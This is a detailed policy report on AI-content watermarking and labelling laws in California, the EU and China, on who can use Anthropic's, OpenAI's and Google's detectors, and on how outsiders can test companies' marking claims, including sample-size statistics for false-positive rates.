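The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2024), or SB 942, required any company whose generative system had more than a million monthly users to provide a free public detection tool. People could upload a file or give a web address, and other software could use the tool automatically. Each company also had to embed hidden information, including its name, the system's version and the date, in the images, video and audio its system created.

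A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of California's AI transparency law from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duty. Bontcheva, Pedreschi and Christian Riess, who led the drafting of the EU Code's marking rules, called the two laws "aligned" in a statement in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. The laws are aligned on pictures and sound, but California's doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help a teacher there check an essay.

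SB 1000, which rewrote the act, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the threshold of a million users, so the duties now apply to anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California. This makes it harder for people to avoid marking by choosing a small provider, but it also burdens developers who have little money to comply. The law eases that burden by letting them use another organisation's checking tool.

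SB 1000 also replaced the term "AI detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool mainly reads information that the company embedded. The tool must still help people assess whether an image, video or recording came from that company's system, but it can ignore minor changes such as cropping or resizing. Companies may limit access to the tool to prevent malicious use.

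Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, explained the changes in *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He said that the original act no longer described the leading technologies accurately, and that some marking methods could not yet withstand deliberate attacks or ordinary file conversion. Visible labels could also lead people to assume that unlabelled content was genuine. The bill therefore dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. California had to rewrite its rules within two months of their start, which supports Gleichauf and Geer's warning against writing technical choices into law too early, but also shows that a legislature can correct such choices fairly quickly.

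The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored a single duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but the maximum EU fine might change its plans. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, so enforcement depends on one of them discovering the breach and deciding to sue.

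California goes further than the EU in one respect. From January 2027, AB 853 forbids websites that host generative systems for download to knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required hidden information. The rule reaches open-weight image and audio models through the sites that distribute them rather than through their developers, who may be abroad. The word "knowingly" limits the rule, since a site may host far more models than its staff can test. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks. This could deter companies that sell removal tools more than individuals who use them at home.

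### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the European and Californian duties. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Companies must put a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people, such as a cloned voice or a chatbot's imitation of human writing. They must also record in the file's metadata that AI made the content and which company provided the service. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

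If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the company may provide one after explaining the user's responsibilities. It must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can use this record to trace an unlabelled item, but it doesn't help someone who comes across the item online.

Platforms must check files for the marks. If a file's metadata shows that AI made it, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata has no such mark but the person posting the file says AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected. Viewers therefore get some idea of how strong the evidence is without uploading anything to a detector, which addresses a practical weakness of the 2023 proposal.

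However, the rules don't require companies to give the public a detector. The metadata also disappears when someone copies text into another document, so a teacher in China who receives a pasted essay gets no more help from these rules than a teacher in California.

China comes closest to checking before release. Public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass through a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. As part of these procedures, companies must submit material about how they label their output. App stores must also check a generative app's labelling material before listing it. The authorities can therefore examine labelling before many services launch, but the labelling rules don't require companies to prove how often a detector recognises their output.

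### Does any law require proof before release?

None of the three requires a developer to show a regulator, before release, that a detector reliably recognises its model's output. The EU comes closest on what companies must build, and China comes closest on when officials can examine it. Combining the two would roughly match the 2023 proposal, although someone would still have to set the acceptable error rates.

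The lack of such a requirement matters most for plain text. If anyone can use an image checker, journalists and researchers can find its faults soon after launch, even if no regulator tested it beforehand. When a company restricts access to its text detector, far fewer people can discover that it doesn't work.

| | Content covered | Public tool | Proof before launch | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
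| Knott and colleagues' proposal | Output of general-purpose generative models intended for public use | Yes, free of charge | Yes, the developer demonstrates that the detector is reliable | Not settled |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Text, images, audio and video | Yes, free in most cases, but companies may restrict the detector for plain text | The company tests its own tools, and no regulator has to approve them | The AI Office or a national authority, usually after launch |
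| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2026 | Images, audio and video | Yes, free of charge, with reasonable limits to prevent misuse | No | The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels, through the courts |
| China's labelling rules | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | No, but platforms must check content and label it | Many services must submit labelling material, but not evidence that a detector works | Government authorities, with app stores checking apps before listing them |

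## Who gets to use the detector, and when

When companies began marking text for the EU, they also had to decide who could check for the marks. Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone check images but have limited their text detectors to selected organisations. Google, which has marked its models' output for longer, also lets anyone check images but offers much less for text.

### Anthropic's private preview

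Anthropic announced its text watermark before anyone outside the company could look for it. On 11 August, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that the detection tools were still unpublished. Three days later, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon" and said it was still working out the details. By 2 September, the company was launching a service for regulators, media outlets and researchers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). In mid-August Anthropic still described its watermarked models as future ones, so marked text can't have circulated for more than about three weeks before the service was announced.

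In early December, the detector was still in what Anthropic calls a private preview. Eligible applicants include law enforcement, fact-checkers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check the watermark in their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access but has set no date. Claude's text carries the watermark worldwide, but Anthropic's examples of eligible civil society groups are all European.

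Anyone can check a picture or other file for signed metadata from Claude. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free tool that reads this metadata in the user's browser, so the file never leaves their computer. Any C2PA reader can also read the metadata, so Anthropic would have protected little by keeping its tool private.

The EU's 2 December deadline for older systems affected which Claude models have a watermark more than who can check for it. By 3 December, Anthropic had added the watermark to older models, going back to Claude Opus 3. On six of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are.

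### OpenAI's research access

OpenAI began accepting applications to use its text detector on 5 October 2026, the day it announced the watermark. According to Rijo, the detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal the user or the conversation.

OpenAI has described the eligible group more narrowly than Anthropic has. OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* offers the text detector to academic and research organisations that study where text comes from, how reliable detection is, or how people interpret the results. In *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, Abu-Fadel (2026) thought a newsroom might also qualify. A school that only wants to check essays doesn't seem to fit OpenAI's description, although it would fit Anthropic's.

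OpenAI also marks text in fewer places. It planned to add the watermark over several weeks for eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, on free and paid plans. It left the watermark off elsewhere, saying that a regional launch gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. A pupil in Paris who uses another company's essay-writing app could therefore get unmarked text from an OpenAI model, though EU law may require the app's maker to mark it.

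For images and audio, OpenAI gave the public a detector on the day it added the SynthID watermark. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply to check more images than ordinary users can. A developer can therefore give professionals extra access while still letting everyone else use the detector.

### Google's head start

Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023. It has also watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). In May 2025, Google announced the SynthID Detector, a website that could check images, video, audio and text for the watermark and highlight the parts most likely to carry it. Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* (2025) called it "public-facing", but people had to join a waitlist to use it. SecurityBrief Asia said the waitlist was for journalists,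 media professionals and researchers.

In November 2025, Google began letting anyone check an image for Google's watermark by uploading it to the Gemini app. By then it had watermarked more than 20 billion items, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Because Google had started watermarking early, the check could also recognise older images.

The Gemini app bases its answer on both the watermark and the model's own reasoning. The reasoning can add useful context, but it makes the answer harder to interpret. Engineers can estimate the false positive rate of a watermark match more easily than that of a chatbot's opinion of a picture, so users need to know which of the two an answer is based on.

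Google seems to have moved in the opposite direction on text. By April 2026, its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* listed images, audio and video as the media the tool covered, but not text. The form accepted only active journalists and verification professionals, which would exclude many of the researchers who could join the waitlist a year earlier. It told freelancers to enter "freelance/independent" as their publisher, but it also asked for an email address from a news or verification organisation, which is difficult for freelancers to provide. In May, InfoQ (2026) reported that organisations could register for early access to a version they could use in their own software, but that version was for checking images.

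### How long outsiders waited

| Output | Marking began | Experts could check | The public could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google images | 2023 | May 2025, through a waitlist | November 2025, in the Gemini app |
| Google text | 2024 | May 2025, through a waitlist, but the April 2026 form omits text | Not among the public checks Google offered by May 2026 |
| OpenAI images | Early 2024 for signed metadata, 19 May 2026 for the SynthID watermark | From the start for metadata, 19 May 2026 for the watermark | The same dates |
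| OpenAI audio | 31 July 2026 for the SynthID watermark | 31 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| OpenAI text | From 5 October 2026, for customers who opted in and then for eligible EU users | Applications opened on 5 October 2026 | No public tool |
| Claude files | With models launched from 2 August 2026, then older ones | From the start, with any C2PA reader | From the start with any C2PA reader, and with Anthropic's own checker by November 2026 |
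| Claude text | With models launched from 2 August 2026, then older ones by early December | About the start of September 2026, for eligible organisations | No public tool by early December 2026 |

If "before release" means only that the developer can recognise its model's output from the first day, Anthropic's new models meet the standard, at least for passages long enough to carry a clear watermark. ChatGPT doesn't, because it had produced almost four years of unmarked text before OpenAI started watermarking. Older Claude models fail for the same reason.

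None of the three companies had a public text detector ready when it began marking text. OpenAI came closer with its image and audio tools, since the public could check for the SynthID watermark the day it was introduced. But by then, people had been using OpenAI's image generators for years.

The most demanding version of the rule would require developers to show outsiders that the detector works before they release the model. OpenAI published some of its own test results, including poor ones, and let researchers apply for access. That gave outsiders a better basis for scrutiny than Anthropic's launch, which came without detection rates. But approved researchers could start testing only as the watermark was going into use, and a bad result would not have delayed anything. Neither launch would have satisfied Knott and colleagues, though Anthropic did more to mark new models from the first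 day and OpenAI did more to let experts examine the watermark early.

### Why the Code lets companies restrict text detection

The European Commission's Code lets companies restrict their plain-text detectors to "verified expert users", to compensate for watermarks that may be less reliable than those in very long texts. This is in tension with the Code's introduction, which acknowledges that the public needs accessible detection to identify AI content.

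Restricting access to a detector reduces the number of people who might act on a wrong result, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. The companies also assume that the remaining users will interpret results more carefully, which they can't easily verify. Google asks for a work email address and the name of an employer on the form for its image, audio and video detector. Those details show where somebody works, but not whether they understand false positive rates. A university can qualify for Anthropic's detector as an educational organisation, but its lecturers may misread a result as easily as anybody else.

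A company could address part of the reliability problem by giving the public a more cautious tool that rejects short passages, reports a match only when the evidence is very strong, and otherwise gives an inconclusive result. It would catch fewer chatbot essays but would wrongly flag very few people's own writing.

People could still misunderstand a correct result, such as a match on a text Claude only translated. A careful tool would therefore report that Claude probably processed the text, but that this doesn't show who wrote it. It should give a similar warning when it finds no watermark, as OpenAI's file checker already does.

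Privacy is another difficulty. According to the IPTC, the Code lets companies provide detection as a public specification, as software or as an online service. For today's text watermarks, an online service is safest for the company, because anyone who extracted the secret key from downloadable software could use it to forge or remove watermarks. But a teacher who uses an online service has to send a pupil's essay to the AI company. Anthropic's file checker avoids this because it doesn't need a secret key and can run on the user's computer. A public text detector would need clear limits on what the company may keep and whether it may train its models on submitted essays.

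### What the public loses

Knott and colleagues wrote their proposal with teachers, employers, moderators and patients in mind. A teacher whose school or university gets access to Anthropic's detector may be able to check an essay for Claude's watermark, but probably not for ChatGPT's. An employer who wants to know whether a contractor used AI to write a report has no obvious way to use either detector, since Anthropic gives businesses access to check their own Claude output rather than other people's work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions social media moderators among its examples of eligible users, and a patient who wants to check a doctor's letter has no access.

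Restricting access to the detector is least harmful where one organisation can act for many people. A fact-checking group can examine a widely shared article and publish what it finds, so thousands of readers benefit from one approved account. That doesn't work for a private letter or a single school essay, which nobody else has a reason to examine. So the people with the least access often also have no expert to answer their questions.

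Keeping the official detector private also doesn't prevent accusations. Axios reported in August that Substack, a newsletter service, had built in Pangram's forensic detector and that LinkedIn was testing a button labelled "seems like AI slop". Readers can go by familiar signs of AI prose, such as the word "quietly", which Anthropic says AI models use surprisingly often, but people use it too. If the public can't use the developers' detectors, people will argue about authorship with other evidence, some of it less reliable.

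A public tool would also help people who use AI openly. A press officer who asks Claude to tidy a statement may want to know whether it now carries a watermark, so they can explain it if a journalist asks. Stellman noted in late November that most people still had no way to test for the watermark. They may therefore publish text without being able to check whether a regulator or a newspaper can identify it as Claude's.

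### What a public tool would give cheats

A cheating pupil could use a public detector as the press officer would, but to remove the watermark. Going by OpenAI's editing test, a pupil who changes a tenth of the words and hands in the essay has roughly a two-in-three chance of being detected. With a public tool, the pupil can test the essay first and try a different edit if the tool finds the watermark. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of passing, five attempts would produce at least one clean version about 87% of the time, and the pupil would know which version to hand in.

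Real attempts aren't independent, because they start from the same essay and some essays carry a stronger watermark than others. But the pupil can keep adding edits, checking each version with the detector, until one passes.

In 2023, GPAI proposed limiting how often people could use the free tool. A workable limit is hard to set. A teacher with a class of 30 needs at least 30 checks, while a pupil may need only five, so any limit high enough for the teacher gives the pupil plenty of attempts. Separate accounts for schools would help, because pupils could then get only one or two checks a day, though some would open extra accounts or borrow a friend's.

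A detector is also easier to evade if it gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. With a score from 0 to 100, a pupil can change one sentence, see the score fall from 80 to 74, keep the change and move on to the next sentence. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, because most single changes leave it the same. GPAI wanted detectors to report a probability with a margin of uncertainty, which is more informative for a careful teacher but also more useful to an evader. OpenAI's yes-or-no answer would be safer for a public tool, while approved schools and researchers could see the details.

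A public detector mainly helps casual cheats, who would otherwise make a few changes to the generated answer and hope to avoid detection. Skilled evaders gain little from it because they have easier ways to avoid the watermark. But casual cheats are also the people a text watermark is best at catching, so the objection to a public detector is stronger for school essays than for organised propaganda, even though propaganda is the more serious harm.

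Image checkers carry the same risk, but Google and OpenAI opened theirs anyway. EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that internet users have already built tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks. The companies seem to have decided that helping many ordinary viewers was worth helping some evaders. However, image watermarks usually survive casual edits better than text watermarks do, so someone testing edits against an image checker may need more attempts or a purpose-built tool.

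### Accusations and evidence

A developer's own detector would probably carry more authority than an outside one. Readers might treat "Claude watermark found" as the developer's verdict on who wrote the text. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, rejects the fear that the watermark will become a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI. He describes it as evidence of whether, and perhaps how much, Claude was involved. That describes the technology fairly, but a hostile reader may ignore the extent of Claude's involvement.

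The Code offers a modest safeguard. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies may let users export a detection result with a digital signature, a timestamp and a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact text. A pupil accused of cheating could ask to see the signed result. The hash would show whether the teacher had checked the essay the pupil submitted or an altered copy, and the signature would make an invented result easy to expose. The signed result would not help a pupil whose essay was wrongly flagged, or one who had used Claude with permission.

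Schools could reduce that risk by checking an essay only when they already have reason to doubt it, and by talking to the pupil before deciding anything. Anyone using a public tool could skip these steps, run a thousand strangers' posts through it, and publish the matches as a list of frauds. Even with a low false positive rate, the list could include innocent people.

The best arrangement for now is probably a middle course, similar to what Google and OpenAI already do for images. Schools, newsrooms and platforms anywhere in the world would get a detailed text detector without having to be researchers. Everyone else would get a free version that gave a yes-or-no answer on long passages, with a very low false positive rate and a small daily limit. The free version couldn't check a pupil's short answer or a suspicious social media post, but readers could use it to check a long article or report.

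The Code justifies restricted access on the grounds that text watermarks are weak, so there should be less reason to restrict access as detection improves. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their current arrangements as a first phase, but neither has said how reliable its text detector must become before the public can use it.

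## How outsiders can tell whether developers keep to these practices

Only approved organisations can use the companies' own text detectors, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies. To check whether a company has kept a promise about marking or testing, outsiders must rely on what it publishes or find a way to test the product themselves.

### Why promises are hard to check

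Many promises don't say what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments that companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed only 76% of the time, partly because the wording was vague. For example, the companies had promised "robust" ways of marking pictures and sound, but nobody had specified what a mark must survive. A company could claim to have kept that promise whether its mark survived a screenshot or disappeared in one.

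The first seven companies' promises covered models more powerful than any then available. When eight more companies joined two months later, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best one. Under the second wording, a company could release any number of weaker image models without marking them.

Companies also hold most of the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Outsiders can't look for a watermark without the key or a detector that uses it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, noted that Meta reported putting an invisible watermark in its images but didn't share the model needed to find it. Someone who sees no watermark in such an image can't tell whether Meta added one.

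A company can also choose what it calls a release. It could promise a working detector before "general availability", let millions of people use a preview without one, and still say it had kept its word. To check the promise fairly, an outsider would have to record when members of the public could first use the model.

Decisions not to release a model are the hardest to observe. OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-2, and the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company needn't tell anyone about a model that fails its tests. If a company launches ten models and reports that all ten had working detectors, outsiders can't tell whether its rule requiring detectors stopped an eleventh, or whether it would have launched the same ten without the rule.

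### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if the team found documents showing that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The commitment on marking and provenance had the highest average score, 92%, but this is weaker evidence that companies mark their output voluntarily than it seems. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got full scores because they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged about 84%. Six of them got full scores, Stability AI lost a point for audio, and Apple scored zero.

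Even the 84% is based on what companies published; the team didn't generate images and check them for marks. One question was whether the company had developed a tool to recognise its own output. OpenAI scored the point, although only approved testers could use its image detector at the time and the public didn't get access until May 2026.

Some companies have described how they met the commitments. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about this, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on watermarking and on testing models for dangerous behaviour, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues didn't accept every company's account. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but didn't say that it covered the company's AI systems. They praised Anthropic for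 a web page that lists each of its promises beside the actions it has taken. Outsiders still have to verify those actions, but they can use the page to see what to check.

### Testing the images themselves

In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators by asking each for at least two pictures, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata and for the two kinds of watermark that had a public detector. They also read the companies' documentation and any published code.

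Of the 50 systems examined, 19 (38%) had machine-readable marking. That count includes five that watermarked only some of their pictures, and without them the share falls to 28%. Six systems relied on metadata alone. Only four put a visible label on every picture. Another five had labels that users could switch off or avoid, in some cases by paying.

Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own model in their own product had marking. Only 11 of the other 40 systems, which mostly used somebody else's model, had marking. Stability AI, for example, watermarked pictures from its own app, but the team found no watermark in pictures made with the company's models on Hugging Face. This is a problem for the 2023 proposal's exemption for products built on an existing model, because the original developer's detector can't find a watermark if the product doesn't add one.

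The study could have missed some marks, because a company might have used an undisclosed watermark that no public tool can read. Some apps also had no download button, so the researchers saved the pictures in other ways, which may have deleted metadata. The results don't show that anyone broke the law, since the EU's marking duty began more than a year later. But the team published its software, so anybody can repeat the test now that the duty applies. If far more of the small apps now mark their pictures, that would be good evidence that the law changed what companies do.

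### When researchers find nothing

Researchers who find no evidence that a company marks its output may have overlooked the marking. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions, because the team made some stricter and kept only nine unchanged. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. One question covers whether the developer discloses a way to detect its model's output, but not whether the method works.

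The index also shows how much careful researchers can overlook. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports for the other six. When the companies saw their provisional scores, they corrected, clarified or added to about 19 answers each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The team also had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. Using the same kinds of public sources as the human researchers, it found more than they did on an average of 13 questions per company and less on eight.

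Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted didn't take part. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. These replies don't show whether the companies have detectors.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts shared the grading, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2023 proposal. In the area that includes watermarking, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI and Mistral failed. These grades also cover matters such as privacy and military use, so they don't measure watermarking alone.

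The evidence given to the experts is more useful, because it distinguishes "No" from "None found". OpenAI's text got a "No" because the company had said it had developed a watermark but was still looking at alternatives. Text from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral got "None found". DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got a "Yes" because a Chinese national standard requires marking, but that requirement isn't evidence that they comply.

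Some entries were out of date. The index lists OpenAI's images as having metadata but no watermark, although OpenAI had added Google's SynthID watermark two weeks before the cut-off. It also describes access to Google's image detector as limited, although anyone had been able to check images in the Gemini app since November 2025. It lists "None found" for xAI's images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues had found identifying metadata in them the year before. Either xAI had stopped adding the metadata or the index's researchers missed it.

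Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices. The institute acknowledges it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

The same uncertainty affects AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only three agents in an index support watermarking of the media they generate. But 43% of the index's safety-related entries for chat agents were blank, so other agents may add watermarks without disclosing it.

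The table shows what an outsider can conclude from different combinations of statements and tests.

| What the company says | What outsiders find | Example | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It marks its output | A mark | Google's images in the 2025 test | It marked the pictures tested |
| It marks its output | No way to look for the mark | Meta's invisible image watermark in 2025 | Only the company knows |
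| Nothing | A mark | Six image generators with an undisclosed watermark | Some output carries a mark, possibly added by software the company borrowed |
| Nothing | No mark | 31 of the 50 image generators | No evidence of marking, but a secret watermark is possible |
| It does not mark its output | No test needed | ChatGPT's text before October 2026 | Not done |

### Whether platforms keep the marks

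A mark helps few people if social media sites remove it. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they handle AI content. Most often, they applied their existing content rules or required disclosure. The others relied on their general rules.

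These policies don't show what happens to a particular file. To find out, a tester could upload a picture with signed metadata and a watermark, note what an ordinary viewer sees, then download the picture and check both marks. A platform might use the metadata to display a label but delete the metadata from the file, so downloaded copies posted elsewhere carry no label. Another might keep the metadata but show viewers no label. The tester should therefore report separately whether the platform keeps the marks and whether it shows them.

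Rijsbosch and colleagues note that platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The EU's Code of Practice encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the metadata but doesn't require them to, so a signatory's platform could fail this test without breaching the Code.

### How many texts a tester needs

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 300 essays that people wrote without AI, and it flags none of them. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts.

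Lower rates need much larger tests, and a single false alarm increases the number again.

| Rate the tester wants to rule out | Texts needed with no false alarms | With one false alarm | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 475 | About 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,750 | About 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 47,500 | About 63,000 |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a platform that scans a million human posts a day would still wrongly flag 100 of them. A company that reports "no false positives" in a test of 200 essays has shown only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. To claim the same limit separately for native and non-native writers, it needs 200 essays from each group.

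The calculation assumes that the texts are unrelated to one another and resemble those the detector will be used on. Three hundred essays on the same question share many phrases, so they provide less evidence than 300 on different subjects. The tester also has to be sure that no AI was involved in writing them. That is easy for a watermark, because anything published before the company created its key can't carry the mark. It is harder for a forensic detector, because texts old enough to be certainly human may not resemble what people write now.

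A developer can also calculate a watermark's false positive rate. Outsiders still need to test the working service, because a programming mistake could make the actual rate higher than the calculated one. Testing a few thousand texts would probably reveal a serious mistake, but it couldn't confirm a rate of 0.01%.

Measuring how much marked text a detector misses requires a separate test. If the detector finds 80 of 100 marked passages, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. A tester needs about 1,500 passages to narrow the uncertainty to two percentage points either way. Getting that precision for each combination of ten languages and three text lengths takes about 45,000 passages, and testing edited text takes more.

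Outsiders can only run tests this large if the company lets them. With a limit of 100 checks a day, checking 30,000 human texts would take 300 days. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to give independent researchers free access to detectors, with no limit on requests. If companies comply, a university could check the main claims about a text watermark within weeks.

### What the Code requires companies to test

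Commitment 4 of the Code covers testing and proof of compliance. Each signatory must keep an up-to-date document that describes, at a high level, how it implements the Code's measures. It must test its marking and detection under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards. It must also train the relevant staff and correct any shortcomings that its own staff find or that outsiders report with good evidence. If an authority asks and gives reasons, the signatory must hand over the document and provide access to its marking and detection tools.

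The Code is fairly thorough about what to measure. Companies must report error rates for content of different lengths and subjects, including content without their mark. They must check whether a mark survives ordinary changes such as cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, or printing and scanning. They must also test the mark against deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy it onto other content.

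The Code calls for "low" error rates without giving a maximum, and each company decides which attacks are plausible enough to test. Companies use their own benchmarks until the EU's AI Office endorses common ones. Testing by independent experts or under a regulator's supervision is optional.

This leaves a company a lot of room to make a weak detector look good. OpenAI disclosed its detector's poor results on heavily edited text as well as its better results on unedited text. A less open company could design its internal benchmark around unedited text and mention edited text only briefly.

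Firms that build products on another company's model may rely on that company's test results. This saves small firms money, but the results may not apply if a firm runs the model differently from its supplier. For example, a firm that speeds up the model with speculative decoding should repeat the supplier's test, because Meta found that speculative decoding can greatly weaken a watermark.

The Code's rule on requests from authorities also leaves out the detailed test results. It lists the tools themselves and the document describing the compliance process. An authority with enough skilled staff could use the tools to produce its own results, but others may have to rely on the company's description unless they use their wider legal powers.

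### Independent keys, public benchmarks and document requests

The most direct remedy is to give an independent tester the watermark key, or detection software that contains it. The tester could collect text through ordinary customer accounts, so the company couldn't supply specially marked samples. The tester could measure false positives and false negatives without the company seeing which texts were being checked. Monthly tests would also let the tester notice if the company weakened the watermark or switched it off for some users.

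The main risk is that the key leaks. Besides changing keys regularly, the company could let the tester use the software on a secure machine without seeing the key. Giving the tester unlimited access to the company's online detector is safer still and would be enough for most tests. But the company would then see every text and could, in principle, treat the tester's account differently from others.

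The tester also has to be independent. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies to disclose any financial, governance or commercial ties to the outside evaluators they use. A public body that accredits testers could require the same disclosure. It could also pay testers from a fee on all developers, so that no tester depends on the company it is testing.

Public benchmarks let people compare companies' detection figures, which they can't do when each company tests different material. A benchmark would specify the prompts, the human texts, the edits and the false positive rate at which everyone reports detection. A fixed set of AI texts wouldn't be enough, because each company has to generate text with its own watermark. The different detection rates that OpenAI and Meta reported for textGrain would then be easier to interpret.

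Companies can tune their systems to a public benchmark. If a developer knows that the test replaces 10% of words with synonyms, it can design a watermark that survives those edits but fails when someone rewrites whole sentences. Whoever runs the benchmark should keep some prompts and edits secret and replace them regularly. Before it endorses a benchmark, the AI Office will consult a taskforce that signatories are encouraged to join. The signatories' expertise is useful, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass.

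A regulator that can demand documents may be able to find out what happened inside a company before launch, including when staff first tested the detector, what results they got and who decided to go ahead. Independent testing and benchmarks cannot reveal this. People familiar with the project told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had a text watermark ready but unused. A regulator with the right powers could have requested the records without waiting for a leak. Of the three remedies, only document requests are likely to uncover a model that a company withheld.

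But regulators have to know what to ask for, and documents contain only what the company chose to measure. The Code also protects confidential information and trade secrets, so the public may never see what the regulator received. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and require companies to publish a progress report, perhaps six months later.

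Independent testing would probably be the most useful check on text watermarks, because few people can currently verify the companies' figures. A benchmark would make the test results comparable, and document requests would cover decisions that can't be discovered by testing a finished product.

A company could make its promise of a detector "before release" easier to check by publishing a hash of its test report on or before the day the first outside user gets access, including to a preview. The hash would not reveal the report's contents. If a regulator later obtained the report, it could compute the hash again and confirm that the report existed on that day and that nobody had changed it since. The regulator would still have to judge whether the test was any good.
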